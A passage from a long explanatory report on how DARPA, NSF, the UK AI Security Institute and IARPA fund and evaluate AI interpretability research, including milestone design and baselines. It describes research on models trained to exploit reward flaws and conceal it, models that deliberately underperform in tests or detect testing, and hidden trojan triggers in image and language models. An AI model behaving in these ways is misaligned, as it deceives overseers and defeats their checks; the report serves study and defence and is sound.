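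The programme dropped the common tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update from November 2017 (Gunning, 2017), still listed seven candidates, including the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator, and CLEVR and MovieQA, two sets of questions about images and films. The second phase was still called "Comparative Evaluations". By the summer of 2019, Gunning and Aha called it "Government Evaluations", with the developers and the evaluator selecting the problems together. Gunning and colleagues explain that it "quickly became clear" that exploring a variety of approaches across many domains would be more valuable than using common tests.

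DARPA had intended the government to supply the second phase's problems, data, test subjects and analysis. Instead, the teams designed and ran their own user studies, and in the final year the Naval Research Laboratory, where Eric Vorm now led the evaluation, scored the quality of those studies. The criteria in its "explanation scoring system" included each study's task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a team had tested its system properly, even if the system itself was mediocre.

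This was probably the most consequential decision in the programme. DARPA could no longer tell which of the eleven approaches worked best, because each had faced a different task with different users. That also left managers little basis for moving money from the weakest teams to the strongest, which is one of the main advantages of the milestone model. In return, DARPA got a wide range of methods and better experiments than it might otherwise have had. The managers came to believe that no explanation suits everyone, since a developer, a doctor and a regulator need different things. If so, a single contest would have rewarded whichever team's method happened to suit the user chosen for it. Their reasoning is sound, but it does not explain why the programme could not have kept one shared task alongside the others.

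The psychology team failed to build a computational model of explanation, which Gunning and colleagues call "a bridge too far". It instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation affects a user's understanding, performance and trust, which did not predict the size of those effects. The evaluators relied on these models to design the user studies. If the managers had applied the milestones strictly, they would have judged the team a failure in month 24, when the computational model was due, and the programme would have lost work its evaluations depended on. By 2019 the published schedule referred to a "theoretical model", so the managers had changed the target and kept the team.

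The programme's managers also revised their founding premise. They had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but by the end they had found cases where explanations made a system more accurate. The Berkeley team, for example, used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence before it gave its final answer. According to Turek, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These are small gains on one type of task, and the managers acknowledge that the effect may not hold everywhere. The gains are still evidence against the trade-off in the chart that Gunning had used to make the case for the programme.

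Gunning and colleagues name two remaining problems. The first is that measures of explanation were still not well established or easy for developers to use, although producing them had been one of the programme's aims for four years. The second is that the work needed computer scientists and psychologists to collaborate, but researchers tend to stay within their own field and "often need to be pushed". The most effective teams combined the disciplines. A milestone programme has an advantage here because its manager can require mixed teams. Gunning asked each team to include a machine-learning group and an interface group.

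All of this comes from people with a stake in the programme. Its two managers, its last head of evaluation and a contractor who supported DARPA wrote the retrospective. They are frank about the computational model but less specific about which teams did badly or how much the change of tests cost.

### Whether language models overtook the programme

XAI's teams explained image classifiers and programs that played StarCraft. From 2026, it looks as though large language models simply overtook this work, and the dates partly support that view. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month after XAI began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half after the programme's planned end. None of the first-phase test problems that Gunning and Aha list involves a general-purpose language model. In late 2021 Gunning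 and colleagues wrote that the AI apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity", which suggests they did not expect what came next.

The plan's main failures would still have happened if language models had arrived ten years later, though. The managers dropped the common tests sometime between late 2017 and mid-2019, while the programme was still studying the kinds of system it had been designed for. The computational model failed because psychologists could not turn descriptive theories into numerical predictions.

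How much of the programme depended on the models of 2017 varies from part to part:

| Part of the programme | Tied to the models of 2017? |
|---|---|
| Test problems (image questions, activity recognition, Atari and StarCraft) | Yes. They suited systems trained for one task. |
| Methods that label the neurons of image networks or highlight regions of a picture | Largely. The ideas may carry over, but the tools need rebuilding. |
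| Strategies that change how a model learns, or replace it with a simpler kind | Largely. They need control over training, which outside researchers rarely have over a frontier model. |
| Model induction, which treats a model as a black box | No in principle, though a simple approximation of a language model may leave out most of what it does. |
| Four-condition experiments and measures of understanding, performance and trust | No. An evaluator could use them with a language model tomorrow. |
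| Scoring the design of user studies | No |
| Lessons about users | Unclear. They came from narrow systems. |

The last row calls for some caution. Users may be suspicious of a heat map over a photograph because it looks like a technical readout. A language model, however, can give its reasons in fluent sentences that do not match the computation behind its answer. People might trust these explanations too much or find them easier to read, and either would change the results. The finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems especially risky to apply to language models, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do harm. A new programme could reuse XAI's experimental design but would have to collect the evidence again.

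Dropping the common tests may have had an accidental benefit. If DARPA had kept them, the teams would have spent 2019 to 2021 raising their scores on problems chosen from the candidates of 2017. Instead, they could choose new problems. A group at Carnegie Mellon University applied its work to finding hidden backdoors in image classifiers, in collaboration with TrojAI, a programme run by the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Turek reports that a person using the group's tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The 2016 call doesn't mention this use, which is closer to what AI safety researchers now want from interpretability than most of what the call does mention.

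The programme's two areas, data analytics and autonomy, outlasted its tests and were still in place when it closed. They represented the branches of machine learning that had looked most important in 2016, and neither covered systems that write text on any subject. DARPA checked each team's progress every month and brought all the teams together six times, but it did not schedule a review of whether the two areas were still the right ones.

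## Running peer-reviewed grants and five-year institutes

DARPA's managers chose the problem and the mix of teams for XAI. NSF's spending on a field depends instead on what researchers propose. Its programme officers, who handle proposals and the resulting grants, have to wait for researchers to apply.

### From proposal to award

NSF's core programmes accept proposals on any question within a broad field of computing. A university group could apply to one, for example, to study why Anthropic's tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Lily Weng, an assistant professor at UC San Diego, won a core-programme award for work on interpretable neural networks, according to the university.

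The group could also answer a themed call. The closest match in recent years was an NSF programme with competitions in 2023 and 2024. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had one sentence on interpretability, which noted that safety may in some cases require new ways to inspect a model's internal logic and find behaviour that outside testing would miss. But every applicant had to define what safety meant for a complete system, state the assumptions under which it held and plan a way to demonstrate it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of the required headings. A team with a tool for finding hidden objectives might have met these conditions. The group studying failed explanations would have struggled, because knowing why a method fails doesn't make any particular system safe.

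The programme officer chooses the reviewers, usually three to ten people from outside the agency, according to NSF's call. A proposal has to satisfy both merit review criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. For each criterion, the reviewers consider how original the idea is, how well the team has planned the work, whether the team is qualified and has the resources, and whether the plan includes a way to assess success. NSF applicants propose their own test of success and the reviewers decide whether it is sensible, whereas DARPA writes the test itself.

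The reviews are only advice. The programme officer recommends an award or a rejection to a division director, and a separate grants officer then commits the money. According to its guide to merit review, NSF can also consider whether a set of projects takes different approaches to a question, whether a risky idea might transform a field and whether a new area needs more researchers. A programme officer can therefore choose projects with a range of methods, much as Gunning did for XAI, although Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had no abstract stage to give its officers an early view of the field.

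NSF aims to decide on a proposal within six months of receiving it, or of the deadline if that is later. Its average was 5.87 months in fiscal year 2024 and 6.49 months in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023 and set the first deadline for 26 May. At the fiscal 2025 average, an applicant who began writing on the day of the call would have learned the result more than nine months later.

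A successful team in that programme could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it also experimented on an actual system. The smaller NSF award comes to about $267,000 a year, whereas DARPA had planned to pay each XAI development team at least $800,000 a year. The NSF amount pays for a few graduate students and part of a professor's time, which is enough for one careful investigation but not for a team like the one behind the Dallas study.

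The lead researcher sends NSF a report each year, at least 90 days before the budget year ends, so the first report covers about nine months of work. After the grant ends, the team has 120 days to submit a final report and a public summary. If any report is late, NSF holds up the team's next instalment and any other proposals its lead researchers have pending. A university can usually extend a grant once, by up to a year, without extra funding, so a three-year project can take four.

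### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal year 2025 and funded 8,377, or 19%. The comparison with four years earlier comes from NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023).

| | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New competitive awards | 11,344 | 8,377 |
| Share of proposals funded | 26% | 19% |
| Average time to a decision | 5.83 months | 6.49 months |

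Most of the fall in awards came in a single year. AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers, puts the drop from 2024 to 2025 at 21%. NSF still committed about $8.17 billion in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, according to Briefly's *Science*, a summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*. The number of awards fell in large part because NSF began paying for more of them up front.

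NSF can pay for a multi-year award by setting aside the whole sum at the start, which it calls a standard grant, or by setting aside one year's money at a time, which it calls a continuing grant. Suppose an agency starts $n$ awards a year, each costing $a$ a year for $L$ years, and pays for them one year at a time. It spends $naL$ a year, because $L$ generations of awards are running at once. If it switches to paying up front on the same budget, it still owes a year's money to each of the $L-1$ older generations. The number of new awards it can afford in the first year is then

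$$n_1 = \frac{naL - na(L-1)}{aL} = \frac{n}{L}$$

With three-year awards, the number of new ones falls to a third of normal in the first year, recovers to two thirds in the second and returns to normal in the third. The number of new NSF awards fell less than this because many were already standard grants. In 2025 the agency cut new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100. It also paid some existing ones ahead of schedule, which further reduced the money for new projects but will free some in later years. An unnamed NSF employee told *Science* that the agency was limiting its future obligations in case Congress adopted President Trump's proposed deep cut.

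The same change affected graduate students, who do much of the research. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal research grants, calculated that NSF set aside $258,000 for each new graduate fellow in 2025, up from roughly $110,000 in the previous three years. The number of new fellows fell from over 2,000 to 1,500. Payments to universities barely changed, because students draw their stipends at a steady rate however NSF accounts for the money.

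Paying up front protects a team from a future budget cut, but not from cancellation. In April and May 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, terminated 1,752 NSF grants worth $1.4 billion, according to Granted AI's *Trump Wants to Cut Science Funding by 50 Percent*. (Granted AI sells grant-writing software, so it has some interest in making applications sound difficult.) About two thirds of these grants were in education and the social sciences, so computing research was not the main target. The cancellations did not result from any scheduled review of results, and the grants had no milestones. A DARPA performer that passes a go/no-go review at least has a recent, documented reason for its project to continue.

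From 15 December 2025, NSF cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two, made panel discussions optional and left more to the programme officer's judgement (Griffin 2026, *NSF's Quietest Earthquake*, and other Granted AI articles). Proposals received about 4.5 reviews each in 2025, so the old minimum did not determine the usual number. If programme officers do move towards two, the change matters more for interpretability than for a field that agrees on its aims. One reviewer may share Gao's view that rigorous explanation is valuable in itself, while the other may want a tool that beats prompting. Four or five reviewers would provide a spread of opinion, but when there are only two and they disagree, the programme officer may have to decide which standard applies.

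NSF also raised the limits on EAGER grants, which staff can approve without outside review. That could help a group with an early idea about a new kind of model, if a programme officer likes it. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, recommended recruiting more reviewers from industry and venture capital and giving more weight to benefits to society (NSF, 2025). Some industry reviewers would have inside knowledge of the most capable models, but the extra weight on benefits would probably favour pragmatic proposals over ambitious ones.

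Still, 2026 has been unpredictable for applicants. Nearly a year after NSF's director resigned in April 2025, the agency had made 613 awards that fiscal year, about a fifth of the typical pace, according to Granted AI. Some universities have received no new awards despite high scores from reviewers, and others are still waiting for renewals, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Congress had cut NSF's 2026 budget by only 3%. For 2027 the White House requested $3.96 billion, less than half as much, and under that budget NSF would fund about 7% of proposals, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still includes $655 million for AI. The request is a poor forecast of what Congress will approve, since Congress gave NSF more than twice what the President had requested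 for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, but a professor deciding whether to hire a student for four years has to take it into account.

### What the grants have paid for

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had $20 million for its two rounds, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supports work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy and its partner, the Good Ventures Foundation, could watch the review process and read anonymized reviews, but NSF made the decisions, and the funders' employees could not take part in any proposal. A government that wants private money without private control of the selection could copy this arrangement.

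The first round funded 11 projects for $10.9 million. None of NSF's short project summaries describes the work as interpretability research. Most of the projects concern machines that act in the physical world. Princeton's team, for example, is building software that monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary, and the University of Virginia's team creates rare driving scenarios to find failures in autonomous vehicles. Only two teams, one from Harvard and one from UCLA and the University of Illinois, work mainly on systems that generate text or other content, and they aim to guarantee or check how those systems behave. Some teams may examine their models' internals, but NSF did not fund a set of interpretability projects in this round, despite its stated interest in a model's internal logic.

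The call required a precise definition of safe behavior, which probably explains much of this. Such a definition is far easier to write for a drone that must not hit a building than for a chatbot, so researchers in robotics and control had an advantage. NSF's 2024 awards moved somewhat closer to language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, September 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois won $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

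By February 2025 the programme's researchers were discussing what came next with other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The resulting paper, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), traces the programme's origin to autonomous systems in control and robotics. The researchers argue that safety matters just as much for chatbots and medical advice, but that its meaning there is less settled and depends on the context. Those funded under the NSF theme were among the first to say that it had become too narrow in less than two years, and the group proposed a new research agenda.

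NSF awards with broader purposes have produced more recognisable interpretability research. Under one such award, NSF's public repository lists a paper on CD-T, a method for automatically finding circuits in language models. CD-T finds a circuit in seconds, while earlier automatic methods took hours. On three standard tests, its circuits scored 97% for agreement with circuits that people had worked out by hand, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. They also reproduced the models' behaviour on those tasks with fewer components than rival methods needed.

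The other papers under that award cover varied topics. One presents SPEX, a method that treats a model as a black box and works out which combinations of words in a long text affect its answer. SPEX handles about 1,000 words or other pieces of input, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of this kind. Another paper describes a urine test for prostate cancer that measures seven genes instead of 18. A DARPA manager who had paid for circuit discovery would ask why the team was studying prostate cancer, but this is normal at NSF, where the award supports a group with a set of statistical ideas and the group applies them where they seem to work. As a result, a sponsor can't easily tell from the number of papers how much interpretability research it bought. Papers also often acknowledge several grants, so one award may deserve only part of the credit.

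Britain has a grants programme with a narrower purpose. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project to fund research on keeping AI systems behaving as intended. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By the end of the first round, the institute had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and teams can receive computing power as well as cash, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

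Researchers can work on either of the institute's two questions, which are how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it attempts them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Interpretability can help with either. One two-year grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to study how models detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, 2026). Nanda's team used the same ability as its main example, so the project's subject is pragmatic, but the researchers proposed it themselves.

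The British programme announced its first awards on 20 February 2026, less than seven months after it launched, including the time applicants spent writing. NSF took nearly that long on average for the decision alone. The UK has also accepted a closer relationship with industry. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the project's early backers, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government. These companies can supply computing power and knowledge that a government lacks, but they also have a commercial interest in what the research finds about their models. NSF's rule that outside funders may observe but not decide would be a simple safeguard for programmes of this kind.

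### Institute awards

NSF selects its AI institutes through competitions on themes it announces in advance. It planned five awards for the round announced in *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, all cooperative agreements rather than grants.

Applicants have a low chance of winning an institute. HSToday reported that a panel of experts reviewed 15 proposals for an institute on the links between artificial intelligence and the brain and selected one team, led by Columbia University. The institute is now known as ARNI. The other 14 groups, each probably spanning several universities, had also written five-year plans for a field that might change before the money arrived. Because so much depends on a single choice, reviewers have good reason to prefer teams with long records and well-developed plans.

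The winner commits to a research agenda, to training students and to getting its members to work together. NSF periodically reviews the whole institute, typically with the help of outside experts. These reviews mostly establish whether the institute is productive and well run, and a productive institute can pass even when one of its main projects has lost its purpose. The institute's own leaders decide whether to end that project.

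Institute leaders can move money within a fixed award. For example, TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, has $20 million from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. It keeps part of this for small "seed" grants, which its member universities compete for. In August 2026, it awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects in its fourth round, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000, according to the university (Ventsias, 2026). The grants should help new teams get early results and then apply elsewhere for more money.

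The five teams will study very different things:

- how people's values affect their reaction to AI failures, and whether explanations suited to those values rebuild trust better than technical detail does
- a certificate course in responsible AI for public health workers
- how people express trust in AI in everyday language
- faster and more reliable vision-language models, which process images and text together, for drones in cities
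- how local governments in Maryland and Washington put AI principles into practice

TRAILS could start these projects without a new NSF competition, which is an advantage in a field that changes yearly. But $515,000 is only 2.6% of the award, or about an eighth of an average year's money. The seed rounds also follow the interests of the institute's existing members. None of the five projects is designed to explain a model's internal computations. The first comes closest to interpretability in the broad sense that officials use, and it revisits a question from XAI's user studies about which explanations help which people. Hal Daumé III, the director of TRAILS, says the institute has moved from model accuracy alone to how AI performs in human and institutional settings. That may be a sensible direction for TRAILS, but a funder who wanted an institute to take up mechanistic interpretability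 could not rely on seed grants to bring in people who do it.

ARNI has less room to change. The Department of Defense sponsored its focus area, the neural and cognitive foundations of AI, and is paying $10 million of its roughly $20 million in funding. The institute aims to use knowledge of the brain to design better AI, and to use AI to understand the brain. Some of this work could be valuable for interpretability, since neuroscientists have long experience of explaining a network they did not design. But if the most useful work turned out to be unrelated to brains, ARNI's leaders probably could not pursue it far without abandoning the theme they were funded to study.

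### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In 2024 NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study the inside of large language models without having to host the models themselves. "Inference" means running a trained model. Reviewers judged the proposal on NSF's usual two merit criteria, according to the award's abstract on HigherGov. But NDIF is more like a shared telescope than a research project, because its users choose their own research questions.

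NDIF serves outside researchers who have open-weight models but often lack the computers to run the large ones. A university group can download the weights of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for free, but studying the model's internals requires specialised chips that the group would use heavily for a few weeks and hardly at all afterwards. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes a shared alternative, in which NDIF runs one copy of the model and many researchers send it experiments.

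Suppose a researcher wants to take a model's activity on a prompt about Oakland and insert it while the model is answering the prompt about Dallas. She writes a few lines of code on her laptop with a free library called NNsight, specifying the layer, the position in the text, the change and the numbers she wants back. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that the library records these lines as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and how they depend on each other, instead of running them immediately. It sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The facility runs the model, makes the change at the right layer and sends back the results.

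The same approach lets a researcher read a model's activity, its parameters and its gradients, which measure how a small change in one place affects another. Probes, the Jacobian lens and the "Sacramento" intervention each depend on at least one of these. According to Granted AI, researchers and teachers with a university affiliation can use NDIF for free once they accept a service agreement and briefly describe their purpose. A graduate student can therefore test a new idea without her own grant.

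NDIF serves only models whose parameters are public, so a researcher can't use it to examine Claude or the models behind ChatGPT. Its hardware also limits the size of the models it can serve. NDIF lists one machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight together hold about 1,130. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, needs about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, which leaves some room for the model activity researchers want to study. A machine with four A40s has 192 gigabytes, enough for a model of about 70 billion parameters. But some open-weight models published since 2025 have around a trillion parameters and would need about 2,000 gigabytes in the same format. NDIF would have to compress such a model heavily or spread it over more machines.

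NDIF easily keeps up with smaller new models. Its staff can load a new model's published weights, and NNsight works with unusual designs as well as standard ones, according to the project page for *NNsight and NDIF*. Researchers can then run much the same code on the new model without anyone writing a proposal or waiting six months for a review. NDIF falls behind only when models outgrow its chips, which more funding can fix.

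The $9 million understates what NDIF costs, because part of its funding comes from elsewhere. It runs on computers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which NSF supports separately. In 2024 NSF gave the centre another $9.8 million for its Delta and DeltaAI systems (insideHPC, *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M to NCSA for Delta, DeltaAI HPC*, 2024). One of the centre's directors said DeltaAI would let researchers routinely work with models of hundreds of billions of parameters, which most academics could not do. Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern about $1.1 million over two years for the interpretability research of David Bau, whose laboratory is behind NDIF, so NSF is not the only funder of that laboratory's results.

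A sponsor needs different evidence to judge a facility. The number of users is easy to collect, but it can include many who could have run a small model on their own computers. Better measures would be how many experiments used models too large for a typical laboratory, and how soon after a major open-weight release researchers could use the new model. If users began asking mainly for models that NDIF does not host, the facility would be falling behind even if its machines were busy. Sharing a hosted model also works best when many people want the same one. A team that had trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, would need NDIF to load its own versions, which would remove much of the saving from sharing.

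### How each route goes wrong

When NSF rejects four proposals in five, applicants have good reason to propose work they have already half done. Reviewers consider both the plan and the team, and early results make both look stronger. A proposal is suspect if its first-year aims appear in the group's own published papers before the grant begins. A programme officer can also check whether most winners of a competition apply the same popular method to slightly different models. If they do, the reviewers have picked good individual proposals but left the field too dependent on one method. Nanda's team changed course on sparse autoencoders after about a year of intensive work, which would have been harder for a set of three-year grants that all depended on them.

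Slow starts are harder to blame on anyone. Most American graduate students begin in the autumn, so a professor who hears of an award in December may not have new students on the project until the following September. By then the proposal could be more than a year and a half old. A first annual report that describes little besides recruitment is one sign of a slow start. Low spending is another, because universities draw on a grant as they use it. A programme officer who sees little spending after nine months could ask whether the research question still makes sense before the new students commit their doctorates to it.

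At an institute, the greater danger is that a project continues after it has lost its purpose. Dozens of people may depend on the award, and closing a project can leave a student without a thesis topic, so leaders tend to keep old projects going and add new work around them. The seed rounds then give an impression of change while most of the money still follows the original plan. A reviewer can detect this by asking what share of the budget has moved between projects since the start, which an annual list of publications won't show. The reviewer can also ask the head of each project whether they would propose it today. A leader who can defend an old project only by citing its past publications probably would not.

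## Writing milestones and go/no-go tests for interpretability

DARPA never gave the XAI teams a score they had to reach, and NSF lets applicants propose their own test of success. A sponsor who wants to end weak projects early needs a stricter test. Writing one is hard for interpretability because the field's usual outputs, such as labelled features, graphs and fluent descriptions of what a model is doing, look like understanding even when they are wrong. A workable definition for a funder is that a team understands something about a model if it can make a true statement about the model that would have been harder to make without the research.

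### The parts of a milestone

Suppose the sponsor wants a tool that finds aims a model's developers did not intend. A careless milestone and a careful one might differ like this:

| Part | Careless version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Produce readable descriptions of the model's features | Name a behaviour that the evaluator planted |
| Baseline | None, or last year's version of the tool | The same auditor without the tool, with equally careful tuning |
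| Test models | Models the team used during development | Models the team has never seen, made in several ways, some with nothing planted |
| Threshold | "Substantial improvement" | 17 correct out of 30 |
| Cost limit | None | The same budget and number of guesses with and without the tool |
| Exit criterion | "The sponsor will consider the results" | A rule, fixed beforehand, for continuing, retesting or stopping |

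The task needs an answer that the evaluator knows and the team does not. Anthropic set up such a task in 2025, called an "auditing game". Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing the secret, and three found it. The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it involved only one model and four teams, and it couldn't be repeated with the same people once they knew the answer. Some techniques from the game, such as having the model continue raw text, need no access to its internals, so the three successes do not show how much interpretability contributed. In a later game, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify those models. Interpretability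 tools may therefore matter more for some kinds of concealment than for others.

Sheshadri and colleagues made such a test repeatable by using an AI agent, which could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) before making ten guesses. Both limits affect how to interpret a score. An auditor with ten guesses can include several common faults without any evidence for them, and a tool that uses ten times as much computing power as another may win for that reason alone. The test should also limit people's time. The graphs in the Dallas study took a person a few hours per prompt, so a team of ten could pass a milestone using work that no certifier would have time to repeat.

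### A baseline that can win

Many methods look good until someone compares them with an easier way of doing the same thing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison on two small open-weight Google models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. One of the researchers, Christopher Potts, defends interpretability against its sceptics.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of sparse autoencoders for these models, and tested each method on two tasks. In detection, the method had to tell whether a passage contained the concept. In steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. An AI judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic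 mean, so an answer that mentioned the bridge but ignored the instruction scored zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting an AI model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
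| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

"Difference in means" is about the simplest method that uses a model's internals. Researchers average the model's activity over passages with the concept, subtract the average over passages without it, and use the resulting direction to detect the concept or steer the model. This method clearly beat the autoencoders at both tasks when researchers chose the autoencoders' features by label. In steering, it did far worse than asking the model to mention the bridge.

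The word counter shows how a detection milestone can go wrong. It scored 0.914 without examining a model, probably in part because an AI system had written the passages and repeated itself in predictable ways. If a sponsor had set a pass mark of 0.9 for detecting concepts, a project could have passed by counting words.

Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while difference in means and the autoencoders stayed the same. A baseline measured at the start of the grant will therefore probably be too low two years later. The evaluator should rerun the baseline on the same models and the same day as the tool.

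Two other studies from 2025 agree with AxBench. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Neel Nanda's team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those used in training. Ordinary linear probes did better and used few resources. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. But the researchers say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the second study, that they wanted the autoencoders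 to do better. They report that promising results "initially tricked" them several times, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Researchers who build a tool have little incentive to tune the baseline carefully, so a sponsor has good reason to pay someone else to do it. The tool needs the same care. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor feature labels accounted for at least part of the autoencoders' bad scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised examples to help choose and label the features, and they report that the autoencoders then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. They acknowledge that this rebuttal is only partial, since LoRA was still well behind prompting in the original comparison. But a sponsor who had ended an autoencoder project in early 2025 because of the steering score of 0.165 would have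 been judging the labels as much as the method.

### TrojAI: testing on models the teams never saw

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research agency, built its TrojAI programme around sealed test models. The programme began in 2020 and looked for trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A model that reads traffic signs might work correctly until someone puts a red polygon on a sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a competition in rounds, each with new models and usually a harder problem. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of AI and to try removing trojans as well as finding them.

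NIST built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of which contained a trojan. They ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. Anyone could download the training set. NIST kept the test set on its own machines, and a team could submit a detector to run against it roughly every 12 hours. Because teams might learn the test set's peculiarities through repeated submissions, NIST kept a third, "holdout" set to check for that.

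Teams had to package their detector to run without them, on a machine with no internet connection. This caused a lot of trouble because research code often needs its author's help to run. But IARPA wanted a detector that worked automatically, and if NIST had sent out the test models, researchers could have examined them by eye.

The first round had a numerical pass mark. A detector gave each model a probability $p$ of containing a trojan, and NIST scored it by cross-entropy, averaged over the models:

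$$L = -\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model has a trojan and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and the pass mark was half of that, 0.3465.

Five submissions beat the mark on the test set. NIST reran them on the 100 holdout models and published the results in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). Three passed again, with scores of 0.225, 0.233 and 0.281, and two failed, with 0.399 and 0.414. NIST reasonably concluded that the teams as a group had not overfitted to the test set. But the margins of error were 0.08 to 0.13 either side of the score, so only the two best submissions, both from one team, clearly beat the mark. Even with 100 models, the other three could have been on either side of it.

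Cross-entropy also rewarded teams for adjusting their detectors' confidence, which IARPA had not intended. It penalizes confident mistakes severely, so teams spent significant time on these adjustments. If a detector classifies 95 of 100 models correctly and reports 99.99% confidence every time, it scores about 0.46 and fails. If its designers cap its confidence at 95%, it scores about 0.20 and passes easily, although it makes the same five mistakes. IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so capping the probabilities does not improve it.

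The evaluators tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all used image classifiers, on models from each other's rounds. Detectors that passed one round often failed on another, although one team's later detectors worked on more rounds than its early ones. NIST warned on the programme's website that a score measured a detector's performance only on the dataset used, not its general quality.

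The gap was widest in a 2024 round on language models, where four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. All the trojans in the official set worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, some scores dropped sharply, in the worst case to about random guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same change had lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

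Making good test models was a large part of the work. NIST kept another 28,235 models that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. Language models were so expensive that the 2024 round had only 12 for training and 12 for testing, with no holdout set, though a later round had 136 test models. TrojAI's final report describes trojans in the largest language models as an unsolved problem. The programme moved on to new kinds of model about as fast as could be expected, reaching language models 14 months after Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Its evaluation methods carried over each time, but teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors.

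### How a team can pass without understanding more

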